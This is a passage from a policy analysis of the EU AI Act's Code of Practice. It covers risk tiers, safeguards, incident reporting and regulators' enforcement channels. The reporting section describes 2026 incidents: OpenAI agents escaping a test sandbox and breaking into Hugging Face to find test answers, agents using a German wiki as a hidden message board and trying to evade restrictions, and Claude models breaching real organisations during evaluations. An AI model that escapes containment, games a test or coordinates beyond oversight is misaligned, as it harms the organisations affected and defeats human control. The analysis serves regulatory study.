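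The company must finalise its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must review the framework every 12 months after the model's release, or earlier if it has reason to think the framework no longer works or staff are not following it. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, published a template for such a framework based mainly on the Code.

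### Which risks a company assesses

Signatories must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or worse;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

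Companies must also look for other risks, starting from broad categories such as public health and fundamental rights. A risk found this way counts only if it meets the Act's definition of systemic risk.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The *Safety & Security Chapter* (online copy by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit) lets companies give this estimate as a range of percentages and euros, or simply as a word such as "moderate". The AI Office therefore cannot compare two companies' estimates the way the NRC compares two plants' scram rates.

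The Code is stricter about testing. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out a model's dangerous abilities as the attackers in the scenario would, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

### What the Code requires of a tier

Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must define tiers for each of the four listed risks. The tiers must be "appropriate" and "measurable", and defined in terms of what the model can do. The signatory may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level. For risks outside the four, the signatory can use other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk.

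The company then compares the model with its tiers and adds a safety margin. The margin has to allow for capabilities that improve after testing, tests that missed something, and safeguards that users get around. The Code does not specify its size.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but argues that fixing the tiers in advance stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This is only partly true, because a signatory can amend its framework at any time without the AI Office's consent. It must record what changed and why, and send the office the new version within five business days. If a company loosened a tier shortly before a launch, the AI Office could question the change, but possibly only after the model was already on sale.

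### OpenAI's tiers in practice

OpenAI published a summary of its framework in May 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines three tiers for cyber offence:

| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Give help equivalent to public sources, or material technical help with attacks that use known methods |
| 2 | Give small organisations a substantial boost, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets |
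| 3 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |

For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches Tier 2 if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. The fixed 2021 baseline keeps the threshold from rising as better AI tools become normal. A model reaches Tier 3 if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention.

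OpenAI calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but it defines them without test scores and uses terms that are open to interpretation, such as "substantial" and "reasonably hardened". It does use scores in the automated evaluations it runs before release, and it decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a new tier. A low score can help rule a tier out, but after a high score OpenAI considers other evidence, such as expert testing and outside evaluations, before making what it calls a "holistic judgment".

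Suppose a new model passes the preset score on an automated test of its ability to write exploits. OpenAI would ask experts to attack realistic targets with the model's help. If the experts found that the model could not handle hardened systems, OpenAI could keep it in Tier 2. If the results were unclear, OpenAI would probably treat the model as Tier 3, since it reports having treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. This caution matters more than the wording of the tier, because a company that waited for proof would usually act too late.

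When a model reaches a tier, the company decides on safeguards. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level until further safeguards reduce the risk to that level. However, its tier tables have no column for safeguards, so an outsider cannot tell which protections apply at Tier 3 but not at Tier 2. The Code requires companies to outline these protections in the full framework, which the AI Office receives.

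The summary has a clearer gap on harmful manipulation. OpenAI has set no tiers for it and describes its approach as "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing before release. This is reasonable, since the harm depends heavily on who uses a model and at what scale. But harmful manipulation is on the Code's list of four risks, and the Code lets a company replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside that list. Unless the full framework contains tiers that the summary leaves out, OpenAI seems to fall short of Measure 4.1.

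Anthropic also started from its own policy. When it decided to sign, it described the Code's frameworks as building on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document that ties safeguards to capability levels, and singled out CBRN weapons among the catastrophic risks. It later published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet a Californian law on frontier AI. OpenAI uses one document for the Californian law and the Code, and OpenAI (2026) describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for both. Both companies based their regulatory documents on policies they had already written for themselves, which makes their staff more likely to use the tiers. It also means that the companies' levels may differ, and the Code does not require them to agree on what counts as a top cyber or biological level.

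### Trigger points

Signatories set risk tiers, which determine what they must do about a dangerous ability, and trigger points, which determine when they check for one. Between full assessments, they run quicker tests, which can be fully automated, at trigger points that they choose and justify in their frameworks. The Code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, development stage, the number or kind of users, the compute a model uses when it answers, or the tools it can access.

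A company might test a model each time its training compute doubles, before staff outside the research team get access, and when it first connects the model to a web browser. Another might test only every three months. Both could satisfy the Code if their reasons were good enough, although the second would be slower to notice a sudden jump in ability during training.

A worrying result, a serious incident or a finding from monitoring after release can lead the company to test more deeply or carry out a full assessment. In a full assessment, the company identifies and analyses the risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must do a full assessment before release.

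### Going ahead or holding back

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must act before continuing, which can include postponing the release, restricting who can use the model, or withdrawing it from the market. The rule covers development and internal use as well as release, so it could oblige a company to interrupt training. OpenAI's framework looks narrower, because it applies to models the company has released and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally.

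The rule's weakness is that each company judges risk by its own criteria. A company with loose tiers can fully comply with Measure 4.2 and never have to hold back a model.

Safety measures must keep the risks acceptable by the company's own standard. The Code's examples include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and giving vetted users access first. The measures must also withstand deliberate attempts to get around them.

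The Code sets something closer to a common minimum for cybersecurity. Each company must plan for attacks by insiders and by outside groups not backed by a state. The Code describes such a group as comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. It also lists protections, such as a register of every device that stores the model's parameters, encryption with at least 256-bit security, and a review of access rights at least every six months. A company can use other protections if they achieve the same aim. The commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anybody can download, since an attacker would gain little by stealing it.

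### Reports to the AI Office

Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margin is and how the signatory decided to release the model. It must also give the results of the signatory's evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each, and compare the risks with and without safeguards. Finally, it must outline how the signatory plans to develop the model over the next six months.

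The company must also state the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold, and it must update the report if one of them occurs. Specific conditions would give the AI Office something definite to check. Other grounds for an update include new tools or training that change what the model can do, serious incidents and near misses, and better evaluation methods. If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

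Suppose a provider notifies the Commission of a model on 1 March and releases it on 1 June. The provider must finalise its framework by 29 March. Its model report is due on 1 June, but it can take until 22 June if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. If the model is still among the provider's most capable, an updated report is due by 1 December. The provider can skip this update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed.

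So the AI Office may receive the full report on a model only on the day of its release, or three weeks later. Companies do not have to wait for the office's approval before releasing the model. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

A company can also rely on a "safe reference model". If a new model scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks, and the company knows of no difference that would materially increase the risk, the company can skip some of the assessment work, including external evaluation. Models released before July 2025 can serve as references without having gone through the Code's assessment, if the company has no reasonable grounds to think them unsafe. This saves effort on small, weaker models, but it can mean comparing them with a model whose safety was never assessed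 under the Code.

### External evaluators

Companies must normally have independent external evaluators test a model, in addition to testing it themselves. External testing is not required if the model is no riskier than a reference model, or if the company searched early and found no qualified evaluators. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A company that finds no qualified evaluators must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

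After release, a company must also give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than a reference model. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it can normally delay their publication by at most 30 business days.

Evaluators must be financially and operationally independent, which is difficult in a small field where the companies under test are often the main customers. The AI Office has begun to define what it will accept. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the office plans to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented the proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026 and published a report on the discussion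 in October. The participants were positive overall, but raised concerns and asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. If the office adopts the scores, they will be one of the few measures in this part of the regime that the regulator defines, rather than the company.

### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 requires the company to assign four responsibilities within its organisation: overseeing how it manages systemic risk, managing the risks from day to day, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board that the work is adequate. One way to comply is to have a board committee oversee the work and an executive who does not also run research or products monitor it. The company must also provide enough staff, money and computing power, and encourage employees to raise concerns.

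The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, examines how to interpret these requirements. It analyses the commitment's text and purpose and compares the commitment with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It also offers a checklist for assigning the four responsibilities, the part of the commitment it found most in need of clarification.

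### Who signed, and what signing is worth

In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's page on the Code, listed 21 companies that had signed the full Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and many smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. Providers can sign the safety chapter even if they have no systemic-risk model, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies use risk tiers.

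Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety chapter. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes the company as saying it "supports AI safety". xAI must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

*A Look Back At The Controversial Publication*, by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, dates Meta's refusal to sign the Code of Practice to 18 July 2025, and Tech Policy Press reported a year later that the company still had not signed. Meta has its own safety framework, which it updated four days before refusing, so the dispute was not about whether to have one. However, a company that has not signed can change its framework without sending the AI Office the new version.

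Following the Code gives no legal presumption of compliance, so the benefit of signing is mainly practical. The European Commission has committed to focusing on whether signatories follow the Code. Companies that do not sign must report their own measures and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code's point by point. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Under Article 101 of the Act, commitments made under a code can also affect the size of a fine.

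Signing the Code has exposed companies to little immediate risk. The Commission promised at the start to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented everything, and a signatory can withdraw at any time.

### How company frameworks compare with the Code

By late 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The report found that many of the frameworks do not explicitly link a model's capabilities to their possible real-world effects. That link matters for risk tiers because a threshold for hacking skill is of little use unless someone has worked out what damage that skill could do. The report also cites a study of how well companies kept earlier voluntary promises, which found that they did best on labelling AI-generated content and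 worst on protecting model weights.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, drew on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored low, which the researchers say may be natural in such a young field. They also found many commitments too vague to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them. The unredacted versions that signatories send to the AI Office, which the researchers could not score, may be less vague.

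Three parts of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index of AI companies, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) and *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), compare the policies of eight developers more directly with measures of the Code. The index lists a framework for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were also not on the Commission's list of signatories. For those three, the AI Office cannot start from tiers that the company has promised to follow, and would have to base its case on the general wording of the Act.

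### If the AI Office thinks a tier is too loose

The Code does not let the AI Office approve a framework or rewrite a tier. But it requires tiers to be "appropriate" and the framework as a whole to be "state of the art", so the office can argue that a company is not keeping to the Code. The Code defines state of the art as going beyond what providers generally accept as best practice. The office could therefore use one company's strict and workable tier for biological risk to question another's looser one. It could also ask for information under the Act, test the model itself, or start the steps that lead to an order to reduce the risk. If the office's argument succeeded, the signatory would lose much of the benefit of having signed.

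The office can also change the standard for everyone. It can issue guidance on how to read the Code, and it has undertaken to review the text at least every two years, though a new version would bind signatories only if they signed it. The office also chairs a taskforce of signatories, where it can press for a common reading of the measures without opening a case against anyone.

All this depends on staff who can judge whether a claim about a model is true. When the Code came out, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. A year later, Tech Policy Press reported that the unit had 38. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations itself,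 including reported compute and evaluation results.

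## Serious incident reports

The serious incident reports that Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires deal with harm that has already happened, while risk tiers and model reports deal with harm that a model might cause. Of everything a company sends the AI Office, these reports are the most like a reactor's count of unplanned scrams, because they record real events. How much the office learns from them depends on which events a company has to report.

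### The definition

The definition in Article 3(49) starts from an incident or malfunction of an AI system. The event is a serious incident if it leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
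- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains this list in detail for a related duty, Article 73's requirement that providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to national authorities. The draft expressly excludes reports about systemic-risk models, but both duties use the same definition of a serious incident, so it is a reasonable guide to how the Commission interprets the definition.

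The draft defines most of these harms narrowly. A disruption is irreversible if, for example, the operator has to rebuild physical infrastructure or has permanently lost essential records. An infringement has to interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale, as when recruitment software excludes candidates by ethnicity. Damage to property has to make the property unusable for its purpose. But the draft defines causation more broadly, to include any malfunction without which the harm would probably not have happened. A faulty scan analysis therefore counts if it leads a doctor to choose a treatment that injures the patient.

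Article 3(49) refers to AI systems, but Article 55 puts the reporting duty on providers of models. This mismatch hardly matters when one company makes both. An agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to act on its own, is arguably a system even if only its developer's test team runs it. The mismatch matters more when another company built the system, because the model's provider may never hear about the harm. The other company must report under Article 73 only if its system is high-risk, and then to a national authority. The AI Office might therefore learn of a death linked to an ordinary chat app only if the model's provider found out about it.

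Recital 115, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, avoids the mismatch by referring to cases where "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. The word "development" also suggests that a provider should report harm that occurs before a model's release. The Code of Practice likewise covers cases where the "involvement" of a signatory's model led to the harm. Signatories must look for such cases in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and downstream companies about any direct channels for reporting problems.

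### Deadlines and the template

For high-risk systems, Article 73 sets reporting deadlines in days. For systemic-risk models, the Act requires reports only "without undue delay", and the deadlines in days come from Commitment 9 of the Code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). A provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, has no fixed deadline in days.

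| Report | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| First | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| First | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the removal of model weights from secure storage | 5 days |
| First | Death of a person | 10 days |
| First | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |
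| Interim | Any of these, while unresolved | At least every four weeks after the first report |
| Final | Any of these | Within 60 days of the incident's resolution |

The deadlines for a first report run from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. The signatory must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, so it cannot wait for proof. The Code allows exceptions to these deadlines only in "exceptional circumstances".

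The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response, and anything the company thinks the authorities should do. Later reports add an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns the company has found while monitoring the model. An incident counts as resolved when the company has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

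The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The template's fields follow the information that Commitment 9 requires. The law firm act legal points out in its guide, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, that the template has no field to show whether a report is a first, interim or final one. The firm also notes the Commission's assurance that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and compares this with data-breach notifications under EU privacy law, which do not automatically lead to sanctions.

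The five-day deadline is the hardest to interpret because it covers cybersecurity breaches, which are not among the harms listed in Article 3(49). The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing reading. On a strict view, a signatory therefore has to report a breach only if it also caused one of the listed harms, and the Code only shortens the deadline for such cases. On a wider view, signatories have promised to report every serious breach. The wider view fits the text of the deadline better, because the text identifies the breach itself as the event to report.

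*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. The law firm Latham & Watkins had already observed in its *EU AI Act* that the Code left the criteria for reporting open. This mattered a great deal in 2026, when the best-known incidents were all cybersecurity breaches.

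### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI began an internal evaluation of its models' hacking skills, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. Other customers' models and datasets were unaffected.

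Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI said five days later the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Commission officials said OpenAI had told them before it went public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, which relays a Reuters report. The exact date OpenAI told them is not public.

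Whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline depends on when it became aware that its models were involved. These accounts do not establish that date, and the public dates only limit when it could have been.

| If OpenAI became aware on | First report due by |
|---|---|
| 9 July, when the evaluation began | 14 July |
| 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | 21 July |
| 21 July, when OpenAI made its announcement | 26 July |

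OpenAI told the Commission in time if it learned of its role only after Hugging Face's disclosure, but it may have been up to a week late if its staff had noticed earlier that agents were loose on the internet. Its conversation with officials may not have been a first report with all seven items, however. One official called the contact "bilateral" and expected more information to follow. If the conversation was informal and the formal report arrived after 26 July, the report was late on any of these assumptions.

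If OpenAI filed its first report on 21 July, it would have to file updates by 18 August, 15 September and 13 October, and every four weeks after that until it had resolved the incident. If it completed its corrective measures on 31 August, the final report would be due by 30 October. The company initially decides whether its measures are good enough to stop the updates, but the AI Office can disagree. In October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their breaches.

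The break-in fits easily into the Code's five-day category but does not fit the Act's definition of a serious incident well. Fischer and Presta note that it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. A data leak might have met the definition, because privacy law protects a fundamental right, although the Commission's draft guidance would still require large-scale interference with that right.

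### The German wiki and RubyGems

DseWiki is a German site that software developers edit together. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used it as a message board. They stored results, exchanged links and answers, and left notes for later agents. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit flaws in the site. According to *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*, a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, four security researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents.

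On 7 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls the timing "the whole question", since the events dated from the spring. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, cites an earlier Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the company said anything in public. If the event counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the five-day reporting deadline had passed long before that public statement. But OpenAI may have told the AI Office much earlier than it told the public.

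Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier's statement is better evidence because he spoke on the record for the body that receives the reports.

Hennis, who works for a training firm, doubts that OpenAI had to report the wiki incident. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account points to an infringement of fundamental rights. He also thinks that agents' messages on a dormant wiki fall far short of serious harm to property. A better argument for serious harm would be that thousands of edits had made the site unusable, but this argument is weak if the owner can restore the old pages. Hennis suggests that OpenAI reported anyway because it had just promised to disclose more, and a narrow reading of the law would have seemed inconsistent with that promise.

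The Commission said it had no formal report about the incident at RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. According to Euractiv, independent researchers published an account on 11 September saying that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and had tried, among other things, to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

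Euractiv presents this as a failure to report what EU rules require, although it adds that the law is not entirely clear on how serious an incident has to be. That failure is far from established. If OpenAI's account is right, there was no harm to report, and even if the researchers are right that the agents attempted an attack, an attempt that damaged nothing falls outside Article 3(49). The Code's five-day category would cover the attempt only if it amounted to a serious breach. Euractiv infers from OpenAI's choices that the company may read the duty narrowly. That is plausible for RubyGems but hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report on the wiki incident, which did less obvious damage than the break-in at Hugging Face.

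### Anthropic's three breaches

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a configuration error that left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic found the cases by checking more than 140,000 past evaluation runs, apparently because of what had happened at Hugging Face.

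Commission officials said that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had told them before disclosing publicly. They did not give the date or say whether the company had used the formal template. If the review began only after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, at most nine days passed between the discovery of the first breach and its public disclosure. Anthropic could therefore have met the five-day deadline or missed it by a few days.

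The definition of a serious incident applies to these breaches in the same way as to the one at Hugging Face. Agents gained unauthorised access to production systems, which is reportable under the Code if the breach is serious, but the published accounts describe none of the harms that the Act lists. Three cases of unauthorised access in one company's records would still interest any supervisor, whether or not they legally count as serious incidents.

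### Events that could escape the duty

Legal commentators disagree about whether the Act required any of these reports. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may not have to be reported. Fischer and Presta cite the same article for the view that the definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover even the Hugging Face incident.

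Even if OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, similar events might go unreported because Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its results. Suppose agents break out of a test and enter two organizations' networks in the same way. At a hospital, they corrupt patient records that nobody can restore, which is clearly a serious incident. At a software firm with good backups, staff repair everything by the evening, and the developer can argue that it has nothing to report. The model behaved the same way and poses the same risk in both cases, but whether the AI Office learns of it depends on which network the agents entered.

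The definition of a serious incident could also miss events made up of many small actions. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents*, published in January 2026, criticised the draft Article 73 guidance for focusing on single agents and single failures. On DseWiki, 3,103 agents made an average of fewer than five edits each, and no single edit did noticeable harm. Coordination between thousands of agents may be the more worrying part, but a definition that starts from "an incident or malfunctioning" of one system does not easily cover it.

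A provider could also try to avoid the reporting duty by arguing that the Act does not apply to models still being tested. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks this probably puts the break-in outside the duty. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, replies in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had to report serious incidents involving it.

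Several texts support a wide duty to report: the words "directly or indirectly" in the definition, the reference to development in Recital 115, the Commission's guidelines and the five-day deadline in the Code. Together they show fairly clearly that the Commission and the Code's drafters wanted such a duty. However, only the definition is binding, and the word "indirectly" extends it to more remote causes but not to more kinds of harm. If a company that had signed the Code refused to report a harmless break-in, the AI Office would have a strong case that the company had broken its promise under the Code but a much weaker case that it had broken the law. If the company had not signed, the office would have only the weaker case.

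California, New York and Illinois have similar gaps in their laws. According to LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, the three states define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met that standard. The states set stricter deadlines. California requires a report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027, New York and Illinois will require one within 72 hours.

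### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The Act does not mention near misses, and the Code sets no deadline for reporting them. Information about them can still reach the AI Office. A signatory that reports a serious incident must include any connected patterns, which can include data on near misses. A near miss can also oblige a signatory to reassess its framework or update its model report, both of which go to the office. The office may therefore learn of a near miss weeks or months later, from a line in a long document, or not at all if the company decides it does not affect its risk assessment.

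Hennis compares this to a logbook that companies keep for themselves, with a high threshold for telling the regulator and a much lower one for keeping track. He adds that watching public forums, which the Code lists as an example of monitoring after release, could have picked up the wiki episode.

Safety experts in other industries value near misses because they are much more common than disasters and often have the same causes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States, including nuclear power and aviation. It defines incidents to include near misses as well as events that did harm. Under that definition, Hugging Face, DseWiki and Anthropic's breaches would all be incidents, and so would RubyGems if the researchers' account is right.

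The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also counts events that hurt nobody, such as unplanned scrams, in which a safety system works as intended. If the NRC counted only deaths and irreversible damage, nearly every plant would report zero every year, and the indicator would not show which plants were getting worse. The EU definition of a serious incident has this weakness, although the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches reduces it.

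### What a count of reports could do

Neither Article 55 nor Commitment 9 ties any response to the number of reports a company files. The AI Office reads each report and decides what to do, so no number of reports automatically starts an inspection or brings in a more senior official. A report only notifies the office, though it may require the company to redo its risk assessment.

Turning the count into a trigger would be a mistake as things stand. Anthropic found its three breaches because it searched 140,000 old test runs. A rival that never looked would have filed nothing and would appear safer on a simple count. OpenAI's record also depended on what it chose to report. It reported the wiki, which it may not have had to, and filed nothing on RubyGems. The Code makes counting harder by letting a company put several similar incidents in one report. The count would also have to be adjusted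 for scale, as the scram rate is for hours of operation, because a company running a million agents will have more incidents than one running a thousand.

A trigger would also give companies a reason to report less. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. People report freely when they do not fear punishment, but a regulator must be able to punish companies to hold them responsible. The EU sends information for both purposes to the AI Office, which is supposed to learn from companies and also takes part in fining them. The assurance that a report is not an admission helps a little. The NRC now goes further by not counting White findings that the licensee itself identified, and the AI Office could adopt a similar rule for incidents that a company finds and reports on time.

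A single incident report can be more informative than the number of reports. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) argues that incident reports show where earlier evaluations and documentation fell short, so that regulators can correct them. Suppose a company has placed a model in a middle cyber tier because testers found that it could not break into well-defended systems, and the model later breaks into one during a test. The report would show that the tier was wrong, or that the testers had not tried hard enough, and the AI Office could ask the company to explain which. Someone at the office would have to compare the report with the model's earlier documents, which takes more work than counting reports.

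If the office wants a number, the time between when a company learns of an incident and when it first reports it would be a better choice than the count. The deadlines are published, they are the same for every signatory, and lateness reflects how a company is run. This measure would also capture delays, which a count misses. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. These cases do not show when, or whether, either company told the AI Office. But if such delays were common in reports to the office, a five-day threshold would reveal them.

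Outsiders could use such a measure only if the Commission published the dates, which it has so far declined to do. The office would have to establish when a company became aware of an incident, which only the company knows. The Code requires signatories to keep their incident records for five years, so the office could ask for the internal messages and check them against the date in the report.

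## Alerts, complaints and requests for information

Article 91 of the Act lets the AI Office demand a company's incident records and almost any other document that bears on compliance. The office can use this power without a trigger, as long as the information is necessary for assessing whether the provider complies. It can therefore act on its own monitoring, a news story or an incident report that seems incomplete. Outsiders can also draw its attention to a company, and the table includes three channels that Help Net Security compared when enforcement began.

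| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | The Scientific Panel | A concrete risk at EU level, or a model that belongs in the systemic-risk class | A majority of the panel's members must agree |
| Downstream complaint | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | Breaches of the model duties in Articles 53 to 55 | Signed form with reasons; not anonymous |
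| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to a provider, such as engineers and contractors | Model providers, and AI systems that the office supervises | Can be anonymous |
| General complaints tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the office supervises, but not the model duties | Senders must identify themselves |

### Qualified alerts

The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the Scientific Panel send the AI Office a qualified alert when it has "reason to suspect" one of two things:

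- a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level;
- a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class.

The panel does not have to prove its suspicion, but its alert must give a point of contact at the provider, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. It must also contain any other information the panel considers relevant, which can include information it gathered itself.

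Panel members can start preparing an alert whenever they like. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the panel's rules, requires a simple majority of all members to approve one, so 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. The rules also allow a silence procedure, which could make a majority easier to reach because a proposal normally passes unless members object. If at least three members ask, the chair can arrange hearings with outside stakeholders to gather evidence.

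Under Article 90, the Commission may respond to an alert by requesting information, testing the model or ordering measures once it has informed the AI Board, but it does not have to. In the US reactor scheme, a White indicator normally puts a plant in Column 2 whether or not any official is worried about it. In the EU, an alert requires 31 experts to be concerned, and the Commission then decides whether to act.

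The panel also needs the AI Office's help to see confidential evidence. A rapporteur (the member leading a piece of work) with the support of a third of the panel can ask the office to request information from a provider. The office checks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and can refuse it, for example if it foresees a risk to data security. If the office agrees, only the rapporteur and the members working on the same task see the answers. When the office has missed something, an alert would be most useful, but the office is also least likely to see why the panel needs the information.

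### Who sits on the panel

The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable terms of two years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one country. On the European Commission's list, 49 members have one of these nationalities, one more than the minimum. The other 11 include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. Most members work in universities. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

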